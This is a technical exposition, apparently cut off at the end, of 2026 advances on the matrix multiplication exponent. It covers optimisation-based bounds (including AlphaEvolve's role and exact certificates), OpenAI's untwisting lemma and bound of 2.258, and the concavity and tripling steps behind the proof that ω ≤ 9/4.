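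Going from ℓ* = 3 to ℓ* = 4 increases the number of parameters from about 25,000 to about 7 million. The tree gains another layer, in which each node has many children in each of the six regions. The strings of 0s, 1s and 2s also grow from four digits to eight, which raises the number of possible strings from 81 to 6,561. The complexity of the problem grows doubly exponentially with ℓ*.

Dupont and colleagues kept q = 5 and used gradient descent, the method routinely used to train neural networks with millions of parameters. It computes how the objective changes with each parameter, then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that improves the objective. The researchers first had to remove the constraints, because an ordinary gradient step could make a probability negative or leave a distribution whose probabilities no longer add up to 1.

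They dealt with this by using the softmax function, which is also common in neural networks. Instead of storing the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the program stores arbitrary real numbers z₁, z₂, … and sets

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …).

The results are always positive and add up to 1, so the program can change the z's freely. It starts them at random values.

Alman and colleagues had included the highest-entropy distributions, with their Lagrange multipliers, among the unknowns, and had added constraints to make them correct. Dupont and colleagues instead compute these distributions from the other parameters at every step, using the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm. A highest-entropy distribution with given frequencies on the three legs assigns to the shape (i,j,k) a probability of the form f(i)·g(j)·h(k). The algorithm rescales f to correct the x-frequencies, then g for the y-frequencies and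 h for the z-frequencies. Each correction disturbs the other two sets of frequencies, but after enough rounds all three match the required ones to high accuracy.

The gradient also has to pass through this calculation. Differentiating every round would be computationally demanding and unstable, so the team used implicit differentiation, which calculates how the final answer changes with the input by using the equations that the answer satisfies. They updated the parameters with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter.

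The earlier program was also slow because it went through the tree one node at a time, passing information between parents and children. Graphics processors are fast when they perform the same operation on many numbers at once, but the nodes of this tree have different numbers and types of children. Dupont and colleagues padded the tree with phantom nodes, which a mask excludes from the result, and sorted the nodes into a few groups with similar calculations. The padding increased the number of parameters by up to a factor of three, but the program could then store the whole tree in regular arrays with up to ten dimensions and process them in parallel.

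These changes alone lowered the bound by about 0.000097, from 2.371339 to about 2.371242. The paper does not separate the effect of the higher power from that of the better optimizer.

### What AlphaEvolve contributed

The team then used AlphaEvolve to improve the optimizer. AlphaEvolve is a coding agent in which Gemini language models propose programs, automated evaluators check them, and an evolutionary process develops the most promising ones further (Google DeepMind, 2025). Here, the program was the optimization code, and its score was the bound on ω that it produced. Testing one version took about five hours on a single GPU.

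Each new version started from the best proportions its parent had found, so progress accumulated in both the solution and the code. The total improvement was about 0.000162, of which AlphaEvolve's stage accounts for about 0.000065, or 40 percent. Some of that stage's gain may have come from longer optimization rather than better code, because every generation spent another five hours optimizing the same solution. Dupont and colleagues do not compare the gain with that from a longer run of their original program, and they do not describe the changes AlphaEvolve made.

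The 2025 paper *AlphaEvolve*, by Novikov and colleagues, presents an explicit algorithm, found by AlphaEvolve, that multiplies two 4-by-4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications, one fewer than two rounds of Strassen's algorithm need. Applied recursively, the 48-multiplication algorithm gives an exponent of log₄ 48, or about 2.79, far above the bounds from the laser method. In the 2026 work, AlphaEvolve instead improved a search for the proportions in an existing theorem.

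### Certifying the bound

An optimizer works with floating-point numbers, which a computer rounds at every step. After millions of operations, rounding errors might make a false inequality appear to hold by a narrow margin, and probabilities that should add up to 1 might be slightly off. Dupont and colleagues therefore ran a separate check after the search ended.

Google DeepMind first replaced the floating-point numbers in the solution with nearby fractions and recalculated everything that depends on them. Sums and products of fractions can be computed exactly, but logarithms of fractions are usually irrational. They therefore replaced each logarithm with a fraction slightly above or below it, choosing the side that makes the required inequality harder to satisfy. If the inequality holds with these fractions, it also holds with the exact logarithms.

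The calculation uses an upper bound for each highest entropy, because overestimating one can only increase the penalty and reduce E. For each bound, the team supplied a positive distribution y with exactly the required frequencies on each leg. If log y(i,j,k) is a sum of three terms, one depending on i, one on j and one on k, then y has the highest possible entropy. If it differs from such a sum by at most ε at every shape, the highest entropy is at most H(y) + 2ε, because entropy is concave. The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm therefore does not have to converge perfectly. The team posted the paper in August 2026, while still preparing to release the solution and the verification code.

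### Two later bounds by the same method

*A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026), dated October 6, lowered the bound of 2.371177 to 2.37115924. It also lists a public certificate for 2.371169353, which a developer using the name BSD had released the day before as *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with a MacBook and a proof assistant*. OpenAI had proved 9/4 by then, so neither of these results was ever the best known bound on ω.

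Zadeh, of the company Matroid, worked on the same problem as Dupont and colleagues, with the eighth power and q = 5, but cut the 7 million parameters to 212,820, about a thirtieth, by requiring many of them to be equal. For example, parts of the fourth power with the same parent and the same shape share their parameters across all six regions. Two digit strings also have equal probabilities if swapping halves, or halves of those halves, turns one into the other. These restrictions could exclude the best solution, but any bound found under them is still valid. They also made the problem small enough for a more elaborate optimizer.

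Some parts of the tree were hard to optimize because they account for a tiny share of the tensor power. If a node's share is one millionth, its parameters affect the objective about a million times less, so ordinary gradient steps barely move them. Zadeh gave each parameter a weight, based on its node's share and the probability that the parameter controls, and stretched its scale by one over the square root of that weight. A weight of one millionth gives a factor of 1,000. Zadeh combined this rescaling with L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients and uses it to choose better steps than gradient descent would.

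The minimum over the three legs caused another difficulty, because raising the quantity for one leg doesn't help if another leg has a smaller one. Zadeh's optimizer therefore worked with the average of the three and penalized differences between them. There are six independent differences, two at each of the top three levels of the tree. After every second round, a separate step adjusted six numbers to bring these differences close to zero. Zadeh still judged each candidate by the minimum, since the average can overstate E.

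The final run took 20 rounds and lowered the bound from 2.37116113 to 2.37115924, so most of the improvement on 2.371177 came from earlier runs. Zadeh did not test the changes separately, so it is unclear how much each one helped. The starting approach drew on notes that Eric Naslund had circulated, and Zadeh used generative AI tools to help with the exploration, the software and the manuscript.

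The published solution has E ≈ 8.10614 and M ≈ 6.05303, while the cost C is 8·log 7 ≈ 22.45884. The bound is therefore

(22.45884 − 8.10614) / 6.05303 ≈ 2.37116.

Each additional copy of the eighth power multiplies the number of independent matrix products by about 275, their width by about 66, and the number of multiplications needed by 7⁸, or 5,764,801. The bound is the exponent ω for which 275 × 66^ω equals 7⁸, using the unrounded values of 275 and 66.

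Zadeh's certificate stores its probabilities as fractions with denominator 2⁹⁶. A checking program, which needs only Python's standard library, redoes the whole calculation from these fractions without using the optimizer's code. At Ω = 2.37115924, it calculates that E + M·Ω exceeds C by about 8.5 billionths. The program bounds the highest entropies more simply than Dupont and colleagues did. Any positive factors f, g and h give a valid upper bound, even if they don't reproduce the required frequencies, although badly chosen factors would give a weak bound. The program does not test the theorem of Alman and colleagues, on which both this bound and 2.371177 depend.

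Zadeh solved a restricted version of the same problem, so the new solution also proves that the eighth power at q = 5 can give a bound below 2.371177. No one knows how far the eighth power can reduce the bound.

### How much the bound improved

The table compares each recent record with the one before it. The last column gives the proportion of operations the newer record would save for matrices of size n = 10⁶ if every hidden constant were 1. The first row uses the 2020 bound of 2.3728596 as the earlier record.

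| Bound | Who proved it | Decrease | Saving at n = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.371866 | Duan and colleagues | 0.000994 | 1.36% |
| 2.371552 | Vassilevska Williams and colleagues | 0.000314 | 0.43% |
| 2.371339 | Alman and colleagues | 0.000213 | 0.29% |
| 2.371177 | Dupont and colleagues | 0.000162 | 0.22% |
| 2.371169353 | BSD | 0.000008 | 0.011% |
| 2.37115924 | Zadeh | 0.000010 | 0.014% |

For n = 10⁶, n^2.371339 is about 1.691 × 10¹⁴ and n^2.371177 is about 1.687 × 10¹⁴, a ratio of about 1.002. The exponent fell by so little that, on the same assumption about constants, the August bound would halve the number of operations only once matrices had about 10¹⁸⁵⁸ rows.

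Dupont and colleagues describe their improvement as comparable in size to most others since Coppersmith and Winograd's bound of 1990. It is much larger than the progress between 2014 and 2020, when the record fell only from 2.3728639 to 2.3728596, but smaller than each of the three improvements since 2022, which all came from changes to the analysis itself. It covers about a quarter of 1 percent of the distance from 2.371339 to 2.3078, the limit that Ambainis and colleagues had established for q = 5. The later step to 9/4 was about 750 times as large as this improvement.

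Dupont and colleagues thought that optimization might yield further modest improvements, as it did for BSD and Zadeh, but that larger ones would probably require new mathematical ideas.

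## OpenAI's September 2026 papers and products that share variables

In a paper dated September 24, 2026, OpenAI showed how to merge matrix products that share variables, even when each product arranges the shared variables differently. Strassen invented the laser method in 1986 to work around this obstacle. The new technique lowered the bound on ω to 2.258.

### How OpenAI produced the papers

OpenAI gave about 4,000 open research problems to an unreleased internal model. On October 6, it published 722 of the manuscripts the model wrote in openai/math, a public GitHub repository. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) counts 372 families of related results among them. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

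OpenAI put the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) converts this, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. The 372 families correspond to about 9 percent of the problems OpenAI posed. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63 percent of these and settled special cases of another 27 percent.

By October 10, 42 percent of the results had a complete proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. OpenAI had by then withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, according to Leech and colleagues. A Chinese news report of November 25, 凤凰网's *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026), gives 730 manuscripts in 375 families after OpenAI added nine the day before. The formalized share was still about 42 percent. OpenAI described the collection as closer to raw research data than to finished papers.

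Each manuscript also has its own date, usually some days before the release. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists several papers from September 23. Li dates the first two papers on matrix multiplication to September 24 and the third to October 2. All three became public on October 6, so other researchers learned of the bounds of 2.258 and 9/4 at the same time. Some manuscripts are dated October 7, so OpenAI was still adding or revising files after the release.

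### The two papers of September 24

The first, *Staggered extraction for exact matrix multiplication over every field*, stays within the laser method. Its analysis of higher powers of a tensor is technically involved, and Li calls the gain over the previous bound slight.

The second paper, *Complex Matrix Multiplication Below 2.258 and Rectangular Bounds*, lowered the bound from 2.371177 by about 0.113, roughly 700 times as much as the August improvement.

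The rectangular bounds in its title concern the product of an n-by-n^k matrix and an n^k-by-n matrix. The output has n² entries, so every method needs at least about n² operations, and when k is small enough, about n² are sufficient. Researchers write α for the largest such k. They had used the laser method to prove that α is at least 0.321334, and OpenAI raised this bound to 0.465 over the complex numbers, as Amanov and colleagues record. For n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants, the shared dimension n^k could previously be about 85 before the number of operations rose noticeably above n², and with the new bound it can be about 617.

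### Partial direct sums

The parts of a partial direct sum (Li calls it a "semidirect sum") share the variables of one leg and have separate variables in the other two, whereas the parts of a direct sum have separate variables in all three. Strassen's tensor is a partial direct sum because its two parts share their outputs.

Some partial direct sums are simply larger matrix products. Suppose two matrix products add into the same output matrix, so that

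C = A₁B₁ + A₂B₂.

If we write A₁ and A₂ side by side and put B₁ on top of B₂, the sum A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ becomes a single product with twice the inner dimension. Similarly, m copies of ⟨a,b,c⟩ that add into the same outputs form ⟨a,mb,c⟩, and m such copies of a general tensor T form ⟨1,m,1⟩ ⊗ T.

Now suppose that one of the two results arrives transposed:

C = A₁B₁ + (A₂B₂)ᵀ.

The transpose of A₂B₂ is B₂ᵀA₂ᵀ, which has its inputs in the opposite order from A₁B₁, so we cannot write the sum as one larger product. This happens in the square of Strassen's tensor, where the A's are columns and the B's are rows. We also cannot compute A₁B₁ and A₂B₂ separately and transpose one afterwards, because the fast method for Strassen's tensor gives only the sum.

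### The untwisting lemma

Li reduced the key step of OpenAI's paper to a general statement, which Li calls the untwisting lemma. Two tensors are isomorphic if invertible linear changes of variables in the three legs turn one into the other. The lemma says:

*Let T₁, …, Tₘ be tensors that share their output leg, each isomorphic to the same tensor T. Then their partial direct sum asymptotically restricts to ⟨1,m,1⟩ ⊗ T.*

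The change of variables may be different for each Tᵢ, and it may change the shared outputs, for example by transposing them. Asymptotic restriction is weaker than restriction. A tensor A asymptotically restricts to B if we can obtain the Nth power of B from a number of independent copies of the Nth power of A that grows more slowly than any exponential in N. The Nth root of this number tends to 1, so it doesn't affect exponents. So for ω, it doesn't matter whether the m products arrange their shared outputs in the same way.

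Li had conjectured this in the spring of 2026, while studying the laser method, and had worked out that it would imply ω < 2.322. The conjecture held for the only explicitly known spectral points, but several attempts at a proof failed, as did computer experiments and consultations with AI models. Li considers the lemma, rather than the new bounds, the main advance in OpenAI's papers. Li also found that the papers credited earlier work poorly, and wrote the exposition partly to explain how the technique relates to that work.

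### How the proof works

The proof takes a tensor product with the multiplication of polynomials in t, where terms from t^p upwards are ignored. This turns every input and output into a polynomial with p coefficients.

In C = A₁B₁ + (A₂B₂)ᵀ with p = 4, each matrix is now a polynomial whose coefficients are matrices. The coefficient of t² in A₁B₁ is a sum of three products, because t² arises as t⁰·t², t¹·t¹ and t²·t⁰. All three come from the same computation, so their outputs have the same arrangement and they combine into one product with an inner dimension three times as long. Likewise, the coefficient of t³ in A₂B₂ is a sum of four products that combine into one.

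If we could keep only the t² part of A₁B₁ and only the t³ part of A₂B₂, the two products would no longer share outputs. The transposition would then be harmless, since we could relabel the t³ outputs without affecting the t² ones.

In general, the proof reserves the power cᵢ = m + i − 1 for Tᵢ. The reserved powers run from m to 2m − 1, so p = 2m coefficients are enough. To remove everything else, it uses Strassen's trick of scaling by a squared exponent. When Tᵢ multiplies an x-variable at t^j by a y-variable at t^k, the result goes into the outputs at t^(j+k). We multiply this term by λ to the power (j + k − cᵢ)², so that only the terms with j + k = cᵢ remain as λ goes to zero. As in Strassen's method, the exponent splits into one piece for each leg:

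(j + k − cᵢ)² = [cᵢ² − 2jcᵢ] + [−2kcᵢ] + [(j + k)²].

The first bracket depends on i and j, so it can scale the x-variables of Tᵢ at t^j. The second does the same for the y-variables at t^k. The third must scale the outputs, which all the Tᵢ share, so it must not depend on i. It contains only j + k, the power of t in the output. (Some of the exponents are negative, but multiplying everything by a high enough power of λ fixes this.)

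For each i, cᵢ + 1 = m + i copies of Tᵢ remain, all adding into the same outputs in the same way. They form ⟨1,m+i,1⟩ ⊗ Tᵢ, which we can cut down to ⟨1,m,1⟩ ⊗ Tᵢ. The tensors for different i share no variables, and each Tᵢ is isomorphic to T, so the result is m independent copies of ⟨1,m,1⟩ ⊗ T.

The helper is cheap. Its border rank is p = 2m, which means that 2m scalar multiplications degenerate to it. We have therefore shown that

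2m independent copies of the partial direct sum degenerate to m independent copies of ⟨1,m,1⟩ ⊗ T.

Let A be two copies of the partial direct sum and let B be ⟨1,m,1⟩ ⊗ T, so that m copies of A give m copies of B. This does not imply that one A gives one B, but the lemma states that it does asymptotically, apart from factors that do not affect exponents. Given m copies of A ⊗ A, converting the first factor gives m copies of B ⊗ A, and converting the second gives m copies of B ⊗ B. In the same way, converting all N factors turns m copies of the Nth power of A into m copies of the Nth power of B, of which we need only one. Since m stays fixed as N grows, its Nth root tends to 1.

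This leaves a factor of 2, because A consists of two copies of the partial direct sum. Li removes it by applying the argument to the rth power of the partial direct sum, which is a partial direct sum of m^r copies of the rth power of T. The argument still loses a factor of 2, but only once for the entire power, so taking rth roots reduces the loss to 2^(1/r). This tends to 1 as r grows, which completes the proof.

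OpenAI's September paper proves its version of the lemma by setting blocks of variables to zero, as Coppersmith and Winograd did. The squared exponent comes from the October paper, whose corresponding statement looks different but leads to the same lemma. Amanov and colleagues use ordinary polynomial multiplication, without the cut-off, as the helper. They need a helper of border rank 2h − 1 to separate h products, so they also lose a factor of slightly less than 2, which they remove in the same way.

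### A new bound from Strassen's tensor

Strassen's tensor Str_q is the partial direct sum of ⟨q,1,1⟩ and ⟨1,1,q⟩. Its 2n-th power consists of 2^(2n) matrix products, one for each sequence of 2n choices between the two parts. We keep the C(2n, n) = (2n)!/(n!)² products that use each part exactly n times. Each multiplies a column of length qⁿ by a row of length qⁿ, and they all share the same q^(2n) outputs but arrange them differently.

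The lemma merges them into ⟨qⁿ, C(2n,n), qⁿ⟩. The 2n-th power has border rank at most (q+1)^(2n), so

(q^(2n) · C(2n,n))^(ω/3) ≤ (q+1)^(2n).

C(2n,n) is the largest of 2n + 1 binomial coefficients that add up to 2^(2n), so its 2n-th root tends to 2. Taking 2n-th roots therefore gives (2q)^(ω/3) ≤ q + 1, or

ω ≤ 3 log(q+1) / log(2q).

At q = 3 this is 3 log 4 / log 6, which is just below 2.3212. The neighbouring values of q give 2.377 for q = 2 and 2.322 for q = 4. High powers are essential, because merging a few products gains little:

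| Power of Str₃ | Products merged | Bound on ω |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.878 |
| 20 | 184,756 | 2.439 |
| 200 | about 9 × 10⁵⁸ | 2.340 |
| 2,000 | about 2 × 10⁶⁰⁰ | 2.324 |
| Limit | | 2.3212 |

The new inequality is equivalent to 2^ω · q^ω ≤ (q+1)³, which is Strassen's inequality with 2^ω in place of the factor 4. With this change, a tensor from 1986 gives a bound 0.05 lower than the 2.371177 of Dupont and colleagues.

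### Unequal, weighted and damaged products

The lemma requires the T's to be isomorphic, but Li extends it to unequal ones as Schönhage did with his inequality, by taking a high power and keeping only the most valuable mixture of the parts. With this extension, if one part yields matrix products of volume u per copy and the other yields volume v, their partial direct sum yields volume u + v. For Strassen's tensor, both volumes are q, which gives the 2q in the bound.

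If border rank r is enough for the partial direct sum, the resulting inequality is

(u + v)^(ω/3) ≤ r.

For a direct sum, Schönhage's inequality gives u^(ω/3) + v^(ω/3) ≤ r, which is stronger because ω/3 is less than 1, so sharing a leg still weakens the bound. If we wrongly treated Str₃ as a direct sum, with u = v = 3 and r = 4, we would get ω < 1.9, which is impossible.

Li also used the lemma to settle a question about weighted matrix products. In 2013 Henry Cohn and Christopher Umans considered tensors with nonzero coefficients in the same places as a matrix multiplication tensor, but with any nonzero values instead of 1s. Some choices of values might reduce the number of multiplications needed to compute such a tensor. Cohn and Umans defined ωₛ as the exponent for the choice that needs the fewest multiplications and proved that ω ≤ (3ωₛ − 2)/2, so a bound of 2.2 on ωₛ, for example, would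 have given only a bound of 2.3 on ω.

Li proved that the two exponents are equal. A weighted version of ⟨a,b,c⟩ is a sum of b pieces, each a column times a row, with weights on the entries of the resulting table. We can remove the weights from any one piece by rescaling the outputs. The lemma allows each piece to have a different rescaling, even though the pieces all share the outputs.

A similar result holds for matrix products with missing terms, or holes. If only s of the abc terms of ⟨a,b,c⟩ remain, with any nonzero weights, the product contributes at least as much to a bound on ω as a complete product of volume s. The calculation can therefore use products with holes directly, without the random shuffling that Duan and colleagues used to repair them.

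### 2.258 and the 2.3078 limit

OpenAI mainly used CW₁, the smallest Coppersmith–Winograd tensor (q = 1), to get the bound of 2.258. This tensor represents multiplication of polynomials truncated after three coefficients, and its border rank is 3.

CW₁ had looked useless under the laser method. Each of its six parts is a single multiplication, so keeping some parts and discarding the rest yields only separate multiplications. With q = 1, the first-power inequality 2^H · q^(αω/3) ≤ q + 2 becomes 2^H ≤ 3, which is always true and so doesn't constrain ω. Any bound from CW₁ has to come from merging products, and the older analysis could merge only those whose shared variables matched. The untwisting lemma removes this condition, which allows far more merging.

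Ambainis and colleagues proved the limit of 2.3078 for q = 5, so it does not contradict the new bound. Their limit for q = 1 is lower than 2.258.

More importantly, Li points out that their limits do not apply to the lemma. Besides the blocks of the original tensor, the lemma uses a second tensor, the helper, and an explicit approximate method for multiplying polynomials, which does not consist of choosing blocks. The cancellation step then reuses the helper many times, mixing the coefficients so thoroughly that the final reduction no longer follows the original blocks. For the same reasons, two broader limits that Alman and Vassilevska Williams proved in 2018 do not apply to the lemma either.

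One known limit still applies to every way of reducing powers of a fixed tensor to matrix products, whether or not the method respects blocks. For the Coppersmith–Winograd tensors, it rules out any bound below 2.16805, even with the untwisting lemma. The limit is weaker for tensors that can be turned back into many independent multiplications, and the tensors for polynomial multiplication without a cut-off are much better at this than CW_q. In its October 2 paper, OpenAI replaced CW₁ with these polynomial multiplication tensors.

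## OpenAI's October 2026 proof that the exponent is at most 9/4

OpenAI's paper of October 2, *An Upper Bound of 9/4 for the Matrix Multiplication Exponent*, proves that ω ≤ 9/4 over the complex numbers. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic in which each addition or multiplication of two complex numbers counts as one operation. OpenAI released a Lean proof with the paper. The paper interweaves its reductions between tensors with the inequalities that follow from them. The account below follows the October 22 exposition by Amanov and colleagues, which separates the two, and uses a shortcut from Li in the final calculation.

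The proof starts from the multiplication of two polynomials with a coefficients each, which takes 2a − 1 scalar multiplications. It then shows that this computation gives at least as strong a bound on ω as a matrix product of volume a^(4/3) done with the same number of multiplications. If r multiplications are enough for a matrix product of volume v, then v^(ω/3) ≤ r. Setting v = a^(4/3) and r = 2a − 1 gives a^(4ω/9) ≤ 2a − 1, which can hold for every a only if 4ω/9 ≤ 1, or ω ≤ 9/4. A volume of a^(3/2) would have given ω = 2.

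### Polynomial multiplication tensors

Let P(a,b) be the tensor for multiplying a polynomial f with a coefficients by a polynomial g with b coefficients. The product fg has a + b − 1 coefficients, so P(a,b) is an a × b × (a + b − 1) array. It has ab entries equal to 1, because each product fᵢgⱼ is added to coefficient i + j of fg.

Multiplying f and g term by term takes ab multiplications, but interpolation takes only a + b − 1. The product fg has a + b − 1 coefficients, so its values at a + b − 1 different points determine it. We can evaluate f and g at those points, multiply the two values at each point, and recover fg from the results. Evaluation and recovery use only additions and multiplications by fixed constants, which do not count toward the rank. Two polynomials with 100 coefficients each thus take 199 multiplications instead of 10,000. No method can use fewer than a + b − 1, because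 the outputs are linearly independent.

If one of the polynomials is a constant, the computation is a matrix product. P(1,b) multiplies one number by a list of b numbers, which is ⟨1,1,b⟩, and P(a,1) is ⟨a,1,1⟩. This isn't true when both polynomials are longer, because f₀g₁ and f₁g₀ go into the same output, so the proof breaks long polynomials into shorter ones until only constants remain.

P(a,a) also loses little when we turn it back into separate multiplications. We scale each term fᵢgⱼ by ε to the power (i − j)², which equals 2i² + 2j² − (i + j)² and so splits into one piece for each leg. As ε goes to zero, only the a products fᵢgᵢ remain. Going from 2a − 1 multiplications to P(a,a) and back therefore loses only about half of them, and a factor of 2 matters less and less to an exponent as a grows. Amanov and colleagues show that the kind of limit that rules out bounds below 2.16805 for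 the Coppersmith–Winograd tensors tends to 2 for P(a,a) as a grows.

### Separating products that share a polynomial

Throughout the proof, a single polynomial f multiplies several others, g₁, …, gₘ. These products form a partial direct sum in which they share their first input, whereas the two parts of Strassen's tensor share their outputs. Here too, matrix products of the same shape merge. Placing their second matrices side by side turns m copies of ⟨k,l,n⟩ into ⟨k,l,mn⟩.

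Products of different shapes each need their own copy of the shared input. The method is that of the untwisting lemma, with P(m,m) as the helper. The shared input now has m coefficients, and the product numbered ℓ should use only coefficient ℓ. A term that combines coefficient i of the shared input with coefficient j of the other input goes into output coefficient k = i + j − 1. We scale each such term in product ℓ by ε to the power

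(i − ℓ)² = i² + [ℓ² + 2ℓ(j − 1)] − 2ℓk.

The piece for the shared input, i², is the same for every product, as required. Only the terms with i = ℓ remain as ε goes to zero. The number j can still take all m values, so each separated product gains a factor ⟨1,1,m⟩. Volumes then add as they did for Strassen's tensor.

### The concavity step

Suppose we can compute fg and fh, where f, g and h are polynomials and g and h have b coefficients each. With the same two multiplications, we can instead multiply f by a polynomial G with b + 1 coefficients and a polynomial K with b − 1.

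To do this, write G = g₀ + t·h₀, where g₀ is the constant term of G and h₀ contains the other b coefficients. Then choose

g = εg₀ − tK and h = εh₀ + K.

Neither has more than b coefficients. Multiplying a polynomial by t only shifts its coefficients, so we can compute fg + t·fh from the two results by addition. The terms with K cancel:

fg + t·fh = ε·f(g₀ + t·h₀) = ε·fG.

Dividing by ε gives fG exactly. The second result alone is fh = fK + ε·fh₀, which approaches fK as ε goes to zero.

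The total number of coefficients is still 2b, but one polynomial is now longer and the other shorter. Repeating the step spreads the lengths further. For example, it can turn four polynomials of length 2 into polynomials of lengths 1, 1, 2 and 4. Over the complex numbers, Amanov and colleagues also derive the step from the Clebsch–Gordan rule, a standard result about how symmetries of polynomials combine.

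The name comes from what the step implies about value. If V(a,b) measures how much matrix multiplication P(a,b) is worth, then two copies of P(a,b) must be worth at least as much as what they can produce:

2V(a,b) ≥ V(a,b−1) + V(a,b+1).

As b grows, each additional coefficient adds no more value than the one before, so the value is concave in b. The step gains nothing by itself, but it produces short polynomials, which are close to matrix products, and long ones, which the next step can use.

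### The tripling step

One multiplication of f by a long polynomial can replace three multiplications by shorter ones. We can easily combine two products, fg₁ and fg₂, by putting g₁ and g₂, which have b coefficients each, into one polynomial with a − 1 zeros between them. The two products then occupy separate ranges of the output. OpenAI widened the gap between g₁ and g₂ by b coefficients and used it for a third product.

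When a = b = 3, the long polynomial g has 11 coefficients, g₀ to g₁₀, and fg has 13, numbered 0 to 12.

- The lowest three coefficients, g₀ to g₂, affect only outputs 0 to 4, where they give an ordinary product of two polynomials of length 3.
- The highest three, g₈ to g₁₀, give another such product in outputs 8 to 12.
- The middle five, g₃ to g₇, are the only coefficients that affect outputs 5 to 7. However, they also spill over into outputs 3, 4, 8 and 9.

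To remove the spillover, we multiply g₃ to g₇ by ε and divide outputs 5 to 7 by ε. The middle outputs stay the same, while the unwanted terms in the other outputs vanish as ε goes to zero. This discards 6 of the 33 terms of P(3,11) and leaves three sets of 9.

The middle computation takes five coefficients of g to three outputs, whereas an ordinary product of two polynomials of length 3 takes three coefficients to five outputs. Output 7, for example, is f₀g₇ + f₁g₆ + f₂g₅. If we number the middle coefficients and outputs in reverse, the computation is P(3,3) with its second input and its output exchanged. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, calls this computation a middle product and traces the three-for-one step to Lemma 4.2 of OpenAI's paper. The exchange does not affect the final calculation, which averages over all orders of the legs.

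For general a and b, the step turns P(a,3b+a−1) into two copies of P(a,b) and one exchanged copy, all of which share f. In terms of value,

V(a,3b+a−1) ≥ 3V(a,b).

The long product takes 3b + 2a − 2 scalar multiplications, which is a − 1 fewer than the three shorter ones would take separately. For a = b = 3, it takes 13 instead of 15.

### The case a = 2

The smallest useful case has f = f₀ + f₁t. We start with four products of f with polynomials of length 2 and apply the two steps as follows. An asterisk marks a product with exchanged legs.

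| Step | Lengths of the other polynomials |
|---|---|
| Start | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Concavity, on each pair | 1, 3, 1, 3 |
| Concavity, on the two of length 3 | 1, 1, 2, 4 |
| Tripling, on the one of length 4 | 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1* |

In the last step, f multiplies g₀ + g₁t + g₂t² + g₃t³. With the middle coefficients g₁ and g₂ scaled by ε, the five outputs are

- f₀g₀
- f₁g₀ + εf₀g₁
- ε(f₀g₂ + f₁g₁)
- f₀g₃ + εf₁g₂
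- f₁g₃

As ε goes to zero, the first two outputs become f times the number g₀, and the last two become f times g₃. Each pair is a matrix product ⟨2,1,1⟩. The middle output, divided by ε, is an inner product of two lists of length 2, which is ⟨1,2,1⟩.

Altogether, the table ends with four products of f with a number, which merge into ⟨2,1,4⟩, and one inner product ⟨1,2,1⟩. Their volumes are 8 and 2, so the total is 10. One product of length 2 is left over, and we can use it in the next round with three new ones. After many rounds, each product of length 2 has therefore yielded a volume of nearly 10/3. P(2,2) takes three multiplications, so

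(10/3)^(ω/3) ≤ 3,

or ω ≤ 3 log 3 / log(10/3), which is just below 2.74.

The 3k + 1 products all share f, so we can interpolate them together. We evaluate f at three points, and each of the three values multiplies a list of 3k + 1 numbers. We therefore start from three copies of the matrix product ⟨1,1,3k+1⟩ rather than separate scalar multiplications. If we instead counted all the scalar multiplications and compared them with the total volume, k rounds would give (10k)^(ω/3) ≤ 3(3k + 1), and the best bound on ω from this would be about 2.95.

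Matrix multiplication now appears on both sides of the reduction. Amanov and colleagues multiply each side by its copies with reordered legs, then cancel the common factor, a square matrix product that acts as a catalyst because it is used at the start and recovered at the end. Cancelling it is valid for asymptotic restrictions for the same reason that the helper in the untwisting lemma can be reused.

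We get a better bound if we start directly with a polynomial of length 4. P(2,4) takes five multiplications. The five outputs listed above contain two products ⟨2,1,1⟩, which merge into ⟨2,1,2⟩ with volume 4, and one ⟨1,2,1⟩ with volume 2. So

6^(ω/3) ≤ 5,

and ω ≤ 3 log 5 / log 6, which is just below 2.695. One multiplication of a linear polynomial by a cubic thus leads to a better bound than Strassen's recipe for 2-by-2 matrices, which gives 2.807.

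### Spectral points and duality

When a is larger, there are far too many ways to combine the steps for anyone to try them all, and the best combination may involve high tensor powers. OpenAI avoided this search by using a theory that Strassen published in 1988. Strassen studied functions that assign a nonnegative number φ(T) to every tensor T and obey four rules:

- A single scalar multiplication has the value 1.
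- Values add over direct sums: φ(S ⊕ T) = φ(S) + φ(T).
- Values multiply over tensor products: φ(S ⊗ T) = φ(S)·φ(T).
- If S restricts to T, then φ(T) ≤ φ(S).

Such a function is called a spectral point. By the first two rules, r independent multiplications have the value r. If r multiplications are enough to compute T, the last rule gives φ(T) ≤ r, so every spectral point gives a lower bound on the number of multiplications needed to compute each tensor. The last rule extends to degenerations, so the same bound holds for approximate methods.

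The simplest spectral points come from ordinary matrix rank. We can flatten a tensor's three-dimensional array into a matrix by using one leg for the rows and combining the other two for the columns. The rank of this matrix satisfies all four rules, and for ⟨2,2,2⟩ it is 4. Since ⟨2ᵏ,2ᵏ,2ᵏ⟩ is the kth tensor power of ⟨2,2,2⟩, its flattening has rank 4ᵏ, which is n² for n = 2ᵏ. This spectral point therefore shows only that ω ≥ 2.

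By Strassen's duality theorem, if φ(T) ≤ φ(S) for every spectral point φ, then S asymptotically restricts to T. The converse follows directly from the rules.

For each spectral point φ, let p be the base-2 logarithm of φ(⟨2,2,2⟩). By duality, ω is the largest value of p over all spectral points, so any upper bound on p that holds for every spectral point is also an upper bound on ω.

Mathematicians have constructed some spectral points explicitly but do not know whether others exist. The proof of 9/4 does not depend on the answer, because it uses only the four rules and the reductions between polynomial products.

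### The final calculation

Take a spectral point φ for which p = ω. Its value for a matrix product has the form

φ(⟨k,l,m⟩) = k^(p₁) · l^(p₂) · m^(p₃),

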